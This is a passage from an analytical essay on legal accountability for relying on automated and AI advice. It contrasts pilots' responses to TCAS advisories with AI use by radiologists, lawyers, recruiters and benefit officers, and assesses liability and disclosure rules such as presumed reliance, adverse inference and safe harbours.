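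Pilots themselves report higher compliance. According to SKYbrary, a EUROCONTROL survey of 3,800 pilots from 90 countries, covering the five years to 2017, suggested that about 11 percent of advisories were not followed. This is close to the result of the lenient radar method, which found no response or an opposite one in 10 percent of cases.

The match may be a coincidence, since the survey also included advisories too short for the radar study. But the survey question was about advisories that pilots had not followed "as commanded", which should have included weak responses. Pilots who responded too slowly or too gently may have believed that they had complied. Radar data can correct inaccurate reports, whether they are honest mistakes or lies.

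Unlike radar data, the survey recorded why pilots did not follow advisories. In 45 percent of these cases, pilots said they had seen the other aircraft or avoided it by eye. Under the official guidance, this is not a valid reason, because the aircraft the pilot can see may not be the one TCAS has detected. In another 15 percent, pilots said the advisory had ended before they could respond, and in 11 percent they said they were close to the ground. SKYbrary estimates that pilots might have had legitimate reasons in about 38 percent of the cases.

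### Who sees the recordings

Airlines can examine an event in more detail through flight data monitoring. They download data from the aircraft after a flight, and software searches it for unusual events, including TCAS advisories. An analyst can then check how quickly the crew responded and whether the aircraft reached the required vertical speed.

The analyst may not learn who was flying. IATA and EUROCONTROL describe a typical arrangement in which the airline's safety staff can speak directly to pilots who have reported the event. If the pilots have not reported it, only a "gatekeeper", a person trusted with their identities, may contact them. The gatekeeper asks them to file a report and can discuss the flight with them without naming them to the rest of the company. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend a positive conversation and, if necessary, extra training.

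A pilot gains less by keeping quiet than a doctor who consults a chatbot on her own phone, because the airline already has data on the event. That depends on the airline's own policies, however, and outsiders see much less of the data. Michalski and Drozdowski had to use radar partly because airlines' recordings are not generally available, for commercial and legal reasons.

Cockpit voice recordings have stronger protection because they contain private conversations. Under ICAO's rules, accident investigators normally keep them confidential. Before they can be released for another purpose, a designated authority must weigh the benefit against the harm to future investigations. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can publish relevant parts of a transcript but not the recording. A court can still give a party in a lawsuit access if that party could not otherwise have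 a fair trial.

A voice recorder overwrites itself, so somebody has to save the recording in time. On 14 October 2016, two Dash 8 aircraft came within 0.4 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude near Sudbury, Canada, after one captain manoeuvred against the automated advisory. The pilots did not tell air traffic control how they had responded, so its staff did not realise how serious the event was and did not alert investigators immediately. By the time anyone tried to secure the voice recordings, the recorders had overwritten them.

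### What protection a reporter gets

Pilots have reason not to report their own mistakes, because a report can amount to a confession. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has addressed this problem in the United States since 1976. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers voluntarily send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its public database.

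The FAA has agreed not to use these reports to penalise the people who send them. If it learns of a violation from another source, such as radar, it may still formally record the violation. But it will generally waive the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, the violation was not deliberate, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes.

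A pilot who knows that radar has recorded a mistake gains by reporting it, because the recording makes detection more likely and the report reduces the punishment.

The EU's Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation staff to report specified safety events, normally within 72 hours, and provides for voluntary reports of other events. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, and national authorities must not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they know about only because someone reported them. These protections don't cover deliberate misconduct, or serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. National criminal law also still applies.

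The BFU's report on the Überlingen collision states that its purpose was to prevent accidents and not to assign blame. In 2007, in a separate criminal case, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company of negligent homicide.

These protections do not guarantee that people will report. A European regulator's study found more fatigue reports at traditional airlines than at other carriers, according to Aviation Today's *EASA report exposes safety reporting divide and rising aircrew fatigue concerns*. Crews at those airlines may be more tired, or they may feel safer about admitting it. Fatigue has no equivalent of the radar record that could show which explanation is right.

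### Why a pilot's admission rarely matters

Suppose TCAS advises a descent and the aircraft stays level. The pilot's duty began when the advisory sounded, and the flight data shows that the aircraft did not descend. The pilot then has to explain why, but the airline doesn't have to establish whether the pilot trusted TCAS or what the pilot would have done without it. If the pilot says another warning took priority, the flight data can often confirm it.

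In aviation, pilots therefore become responsible when the system gives advice, whether or not they rely on it. Denying reliance does not help a pilot, because the violation is usually ignoring the advice. The hospital in Dr Lund's case would have to prove that the AI result changed her report, which is harder.

A pilot's word still matters when the pilot claims an exception, for example that following the advice would have been unsafe. But the question is then whether the pilot had a good reason to override the advice, and other evidence can support or contradict the pilot's explanation.

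The radar figures show that pilots don't always follow automated advice, even with a clear rule and good instruments. The figures don't show whether anyone was held responsible, because the study did not identify pilots. Professional pilots in simulators were no more careful when researchers told them they would be accountable, so the weak responses are not very surprising. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot now avoids the problem by flying the advised manoeuvre while the pilots monitor it.

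### Where hospitals and offices differ

TCAS advice has several features that make this arrangement practical. Most AI advice in hospitals and offices lacks them.

| | TCAS advisory | AI result on a brain scan | AI ranking of job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it appears | About once in 7,000 flight hours | Potentially on every scan | For every applicant |
| Form | A short list of standard vertical commands | A flag or no flag, with different software for different conditions | A list whose meaning depends on the employer's criteria |
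| Required response | Usually follow it, starting within five seconds | Use clinical judgement | No standard response |
| When the outcome is known | Usually within a minute | Days or years later, if ever | Almost never for people the employer rejects |
| Independent record | Radar and flight data | Only what the hospital logs | Only what the employer logs |

An airline can investigate every advisory because there are only a few a month, but a hospital can't discuss every scan this closely. The commands are also standard, so radar data can be checked automatically to see whether an aircraft climbed when told to, but no instrument can measure whether a recruiter gave a ranking the right amount of weight.

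The rule to follow the advice also depends on how good the advice is. IATA and EUROCONTROL estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, although they acknowledge that it can occasionally create a dangerous encounter. A hospital that required its radiologists to report every flag would put false alarms like those in Medica's audit into patients' records. Another reason to obey TCAS is that the crew of a second aircraft may be acting on the matching advice, whereas a radiologist who overrides a flag doesn't make anyone else's correct decision dangerous.

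The outcome of an encounter is known quickly, but a safe flight doesn't prove that the pilot responded correctly, because two aircraft usually pass each other safely even when a pilot ignores an advisory. In the closest encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski examined, crews that followed an advisory to descend passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 407 feet, compared with 60 feet for crews that did the opposite. But those averages come from only four and two cases, respectively. They also point out that a full safety assessment would need an estimate of how close the aircraft would have come without TCAS.

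Aviation records are weakest on the problem that matters most in the CT case, which is people relying on a system's lack of warnings. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and *AIRHILT* (2025) notes that TCAS's designers deliberately suppress resolution advisories at low altitude. A pilot who stops looking outside because TCAS has issued no warning is relying on it, but there is no advisory to compare with the aircraft's movement on radar.

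Pilots can also misunderstand why a system gives no advice. Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights, or 0.6 percent of those they checked, with TCAS in a mode that displays nearby traffic but never issues instructions to climb or descend. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. Because the screen still showed other aircraft, the crews might not have noticed that they would get no instructions for avoiding one.

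## Rules that make hiding reliance less attractive

Unlike a pilot who receives a TCAS advisory, a radiologist can gain by hiding her reliance on AI advice. In the earlier model, hiding is cheaper for her when

*qS* < *D* + *p*(*L_o* − *L_h*).

Here *q* is the chance of detection, *S* the sanction, *D* the cost of being open, *p* the chance of a claim, and *L_o* and *L_h* her expected losses per claim when her reliance is open or hidden. In the main example, hiding saved her $60 per case, and only a sanction above $6,000 would have deterred her. Six rules could lower the $6,000 threshold by changing one or more parts of the condition.

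### Presuming reliance once the advice appears

Courts could presume that a decider relied on any advice that appeared on her screen, unless she or her employer proves otherwise. Colorado's draft presumption is narrower because it also requires the advice to be consistent with the outcome. Under the broader rule, Dr Lund would gain little by leaving the AI out of her report, because the hospital's log would show that she had seen the result. Her expected loss from hiding, *L_h*, would move closer to *L_o*. If it rose from $60,000 to $90,000, hiding would save her $30 per case, and a sanction would only have to exceed $3,000 to deter it.

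Patients gain because they no longer have to prove what a doctor was thinking. Dr Osei loses unless her hospital recorded her first judgement, because a court would otherwise presume that she relied on a result she opened after making up her mind. She might also use the presumption to blame the software for her own mistake, without having to lie about relying on it. Courts could prevent this by letting only the injured person use the presumption.

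A hospital might respond to a presumption of reliance by switching the software off, or its doctors might stop opening the results. Some patients would then suffer bleeds that the software would have caught. But presuming reliance is different from presuming fault, and a doctor who relied sensibly has a good defence. Avoiding AI is also risky, because once a technology is common enough in a specialty, not using it could fall below the standard of care, as the law professor David Simon says in Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026). This is less reassuring in the case of recruiters, who have no similar duty to use good software.

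The presumption does nothing about a chatbot on a doctor's own phone, because the hospital has no log showing what the chatbot displayed.

### Making the signer responsible

Lawyers are responsible for the court documents they sign, whether or not they used AI. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.* (2026), Judge John Bush of the Sixth Circuit described appeal briefs containing more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. The court ordered the two lawyers to say who had written the briefs, whether they had used generative AI, and how they had checked the citations. They refused to answer and called the order void.

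The court held that lawyers must read and verify every citation, "whether provided by generative AI or any other source", so it could sanction them without establishing whether AI had written anything. It fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs.

If the signer is equally liable whether or not she hides her reliance, *L_o* and *L_h* are the same and hiding saves her only *D*. In the main example, *D* is $20 per case, so the sanction would have to exceed $2,000 to deter hiding.

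Courts can also punish lawyers for being evasive about their use of AI. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), by Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod of the Fifth Circuit, concerns a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious errors. The lawyer first blamed publicly available versions of the cases, and mentioned AI only when the court asked her directly. The court fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. It had earlier considered making lawyers certify that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the text, but dropped the idea because existing rules already required accurate filings. A lawyer willing to mislead the court about AI might have signed a false certificate anyway.

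Admitting AI use doesn't always lead to leniency. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), the Sixth Circuit removed a court-appointed lawyer who admitted drafting briefs with AI, and refused to pay him for the appeal. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* describes a lawyer who admitted using ChatGPT and said she had not meant to mislead anyone. The Tenth Circuit sanctioned her because it judged her conduct rather than her intentions.

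A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated citations but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for it. The judge may have spared him for his candour or because he had less to do with the mistakes.

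Extending this rule to other professions is a problem because the signer may have little control over the software. Physicians Practice quotes an executive at a malpractice insurer who says doctors bear the primary legal risk because they sign the record. It also cites a 2024 paper that calls clinicians potential "liability sinks" for AI. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device can often meet its own duty by telling the doctor about the risks.

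The rule is easier to defend where the advice is easy to check. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes, and so can her opponent. In *Whiting*, a footnote in the city's brief prompted the court to examine the citations. A radiologist has no comparable way to check whether a faint patch is a bleed. The rule also works badly when an organisation pays people to sign without looking, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, because their signatures then hide the software's role.

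### Making the deployer pay

A patient could avoid the question of reliance if the hospital were liable for every substandard report it issued, whoever or whatever caused the mistake. Hospitals are commonly liable for their employees' negligence already, but the patient first has to prove it.

*AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) argues that this approach will struggle as people become less involved in decisions. Courts could instead ask whether the organisation as a whole failed to meet an objective standard of care. Petrin doesn't expect many cases in which nobody is responsible, because harm usually results from a failure in something like design, testing, deployment or supervision. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) warns that a human who takes part in an AI decision can shield the system's creator from liability. Tschider proposes shifting liability to people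 outside the decision, such as those who design and test the system.

If the hospital takes over nine-tenths of Dr Lund's expected losses, her *L_o* falls to $10,000 and her *L_h* to $6,000, so hiding saves her $24 per case. *D* accounts for $20 of that, and the hospital can reduce *D* by making disclosure quick and not holding it against her. The hospital would also have a stronger reason to look for secret chatbot use, and looking for it would raise *q*.

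This works only if the hospital is liable for errors in any of its reports. If it had to pay only when AI had contributed to the error, it would have its own reason to hide the AI's role. The hospital could also undo the benefit to Dr Lund by dismissing her after a claim, or avoid paying by arguing that its radiologists are independent contractors.

Hospitals could fairly complain about paying for flaws they can't see, and a small hospital might stop buying useful software. But a hospital can test a system on its own scans before using it, buy insurance, and negotiate for the developer to cover some losses. An individual radiologist can do very little of this. Shifting the whole cost to the hospital could make her less careful, so professional discipline would still have a role.

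The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers, including AI developers, strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products. A hospital can also count as a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, has one designed for it, presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its own name on one, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service. A radiologist's carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes a patient, and the developer can't limit that liability by contract. A licence like HeartWise's, which left final decisions to the doctors, would therefore probably not protect it.

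European politicians disagree about whether the EU needs a new AI liability law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for one in October. A centre-right member replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. However, the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation.

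### Assuming the worst about missing records

A hospital that loses its log of AI results may be better off than one that keeps it. Courts can remove this advantage by assuming that the missing records would have hurt the hospital's case. This assumption, called an adverse inference, raises *L_h*.

American federal courts limit the use of adverse inferences for lost electronic records. They can tell a jury to presume that the records would have hurt the party that lost them only if that party lost them on purpose to keep them from its opponent. The party must also have had a duty to preserve them because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one. A hospital that never kept a log hasn't lost anything, so the inference works best alongside a duty to keep records, such as California's rule on AI drafts of police reports.

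The Product Liability Directive goes further against developers. Suppose a program first sold in 2027 tells Dr Lund "no abnormality found", and her patient sues its developer. The case could proceed as follows:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
2. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the program was defective.
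3. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect. A missed bleed is typical of a program that overlooks bleeds.
4. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows they are likely.

The developer can try to rebut each presumption. But presuming that the defect caused the injury comes close to presuming that Dr Lund relied on the result, because a result she ignored could not have caused her mistake. The developer's best rebuttal would be a record like Dr Osei's, showing that the radiologist had made up her mind before seeing the result. This gives developers a reason to build products that keep such records.

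The directive's disclosure rule applies only to evidence the defendant holds. If the hospital has the decision record and isn't a defendant, the patient has to obtain it under national law. The directive also excludes software already on the market before 9 December 2026, unless somebody later modifies it substantially. It covers personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

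In *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) doubted that easier proof is enough. They considered the disclosure rules and presumptions in the EU's since-withdrawn AI Liability Directive too weak, partly because language models behave unpredictably. They favoured strict liability, which the Product Liability Directive provides. But the patient still has to show that the program was defective, and missing one bleed doesn't necessarily make it so.

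Records also disappear for innocent reasons, so a small clinic whose server failed could lose a case it should have won. The court could let it rebut the inference by showing, for example, that the failure erased every patient's records that night, not just the injured patient's. False records are a harder problem. The rule penalizes only missing records, so a clinic that expects to lose without a record may be tempted to invent one. The rule therefore needs logs that reveal later changes.

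### A safe harbour for recorded checks

A safe harbour would reduce a decider's liability if she recorded her reliance and checked the advice in an approved way. This would lower *L_o*, but in the main example, openness pays without any threat of punishment only if *L_o* falls from $100,000 to below $40,000. If the extra checks cost $10 per case, *D* rises to $30 and *L_o* has to fall below $30,000.

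For a recruiter whose applicants sue a tenth as often, even complete immunity would not make openness the better choice. Hiding her reliance would avoid the $20 cost of openness and lose only $6 in expected protection, so she would still save $14 per case.

A safe harbour would benefit Dr Lund and could help the hospital learn more about how its staff use AI. But the injured patient would lose whatever compensation the doctor no longer owed, unless the hospital had to pay it instead.

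The most obvious danger is box-ticking. If adding "AI result considered, images reviewed" to every report protected Dr Lund, she would have a strong reason to add it whether or not it was true. Regulators could ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a specific reason for accepting the advice, supported by the image viewer's log. They could also require the department to pass regular tests that include wrong AI advice.

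However, stricter conditions make the protection less certain. If Dr Lund doesn't know whether a court will accept her checks, the safe harbour does less to reduce her expected loss. The approved checks therefore need to be clear enough to follow but hard to pass without examining the case. Such checks are probably easier to design for a single drug calculation than for a long medical report.

### Keeping safety reports out of court

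Hospitals also need to learn about reliance that didn't lead to a lawsuit. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 encourages health-care providers to report errors and near misses to independent patient safety organisations. These reports are privileged, so a patient suing the hospital generally can't obtain them or use them as evidence. The Act also forbids employers to punish staff for reporting in good faith.

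Dr Lund could tell such an organisation that she had dropped her suspicion of a bleed because the AI found nothing. The privilege lowers *L_o* for this safety report because the disclosure would not add to her expected loss in court. She would still face the same risk if she wrote this in the patient's medical record, because the Act doesn't protect original patient records. If several doctors report the same habit, the hospital can look for it in other cases, which raises *q*.

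A hospital could use privilege to withhold evidence that an injured patient needs, by putting its decision records into the protected reporting system. The best way to prevent this is to keep the AI result, the doctor's first judgement, the final decision and their times available to the patient, while making later reflections confidential, such as Dr Lund's explanation of why she trusted the software. The patient would probably still have most of the evidence she needs, because she could show that Dr Lund wrote "possible bleed" and changed her mind 28 seconds after seeing the AI result.

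Courts have made similar distinctions. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the federal privilege did not cover incident reports that state law already required hospitals to keep. In *Whiting*, Bush said that lawyers' notes, drafts and legal advice can be privileged, but that whether and how they had checked their citations was not. But if doctors can't predict what a court will treat as privileged, many may decide it is safer to say nothing.

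### Decisions in which nobody relied

Some AI systems now make decisions that no professional approves beforehand. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes acne prescriptions. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made. From then on, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

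Suppose the AI prescribes the 50th, 300th and 900th patients a cream they are allergic to. The physician who approved the 50th patient's prescription may have relied on the AI. The 300th patient might already be using the cream by the time a physician looks at her case. If the 900th patient isn't in the weekly sample, no physician sees her case.

When a company's AI prescribes a treatment without a physician, a pharmacist may fill the prescription and the patient may use it, but neither chose the treatment. The patient's reliance might support a claim against the company, as Moffatt's did against Air Canada, but it can't give a physician a duty to her, because no physician relied on the AI. A rule that did no more than make professionals responsible for their reliance would therefore reward a company for removing the professional.

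The weekly sample mainly protects later patients, and because it is small, it can miss a problem for months. In an invented example, one prescription in 200 is wrong and the physician checks 20 a week. She has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing a mistake in any given week and about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one over ten weeks, assuming that the error rate stays the same and she recognises every mistake she sees.

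Another Utah pilot uses a similar approach for prescription renewals. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 of Doctronic's renewals in each category of medication and then a random 10 percent, so the other 90 percent of later renewals would have no reviewer. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) responded to a letter recommending that the state suspend the programme by saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

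A company that deploys an AI can still be liable when no human makes the decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for properly monitoring and operating its service. Nolla's terms of service can't exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. But the agreement doesn't make Nolla strictly liable, so an injured patient still needs a legal ground for her claim, such as negligence.

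An adverse inference also works, because the company runs the system and can record every prescription. A presumption of reliance doesn't work, because no decider saw the AI's advice. Making the signer responsible helps only if the law treats the company as the signer. A safe harbour for recorded reliance would have nothing to protect, although lawmakers could design a different one for companies that monitor their systems well. If the company qualifies as a health-care provider, privilege could still encourage it to report mistakes it finds in the weekly sample.

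### One refused benefit

Ms Castell applies for a disability benefit. The agency's AI system uses her file to draft a refusal, which states that no doctor has found her unable to work. In a letter on page 40 of the file, a specialist says she is unable to work. Mr Brandt, the officer responsible, reads the draft for a minute, adds "I have considered all the evidence" and signs it. Ms Castell wins her appeal eight months later and receives the missed payments, but by then she has lost her flat.

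Ms Castell can spot the factual mistake because she knows her own medical history. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute over military drug coverage, the person challenging the government noticed fabricated quotations in the government lawyer's filing, and the court agreed they were fabricated. But Ms Castell can't tell from the letter that AI drafted it, or whether Mr Brandt would have refused her without the draft.

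Public agencies often have special protection from claims for damages. The table assumes that the law lets her sue and that lawmakers have extended each rule to benefits decisions.

| Rule | Term it changes | What happens in her case | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume reliance | Raises *L_h* | The agency has to prove that Mr Brandt would have refused her without the draft | He used a chatbot that the agency didn't log |
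| Make the signer responsible | Closes the gap between *L_o* and *L_h* | Mr Brandt is responsible for missing the letter, whoever wrote the refusal | The agency gives him too little time to read the file |
| Make the deployer pay | Shrinks the gap for Mr Brandt and may raise *q* | The agency pays for its faulty process without a dispute over reliance | It pays, then blames Mr Brandt and changes nothing |
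| Draw an adverse inference | Raises *L_h* | If the agency deleted the draft, the court assumes that the draft contained the mistake | The agency had no duty to keep drafts, and the EU directive doesn't cover a lost benefit |
| Offer a safe harbour | Lowers *L_o* but may raise *D* | Mr Brandt is protected if he recorded his reliance and checked the file, and the agency pays instead | He opens every page without reading it |
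| Protect safety reports | Lowers *L_o* for those reports and may raise *q* | Mr Brandt can report that the system misses specialists' letters, which helps later applicants | The agency labels the original draft a safety report and withholds it from her |
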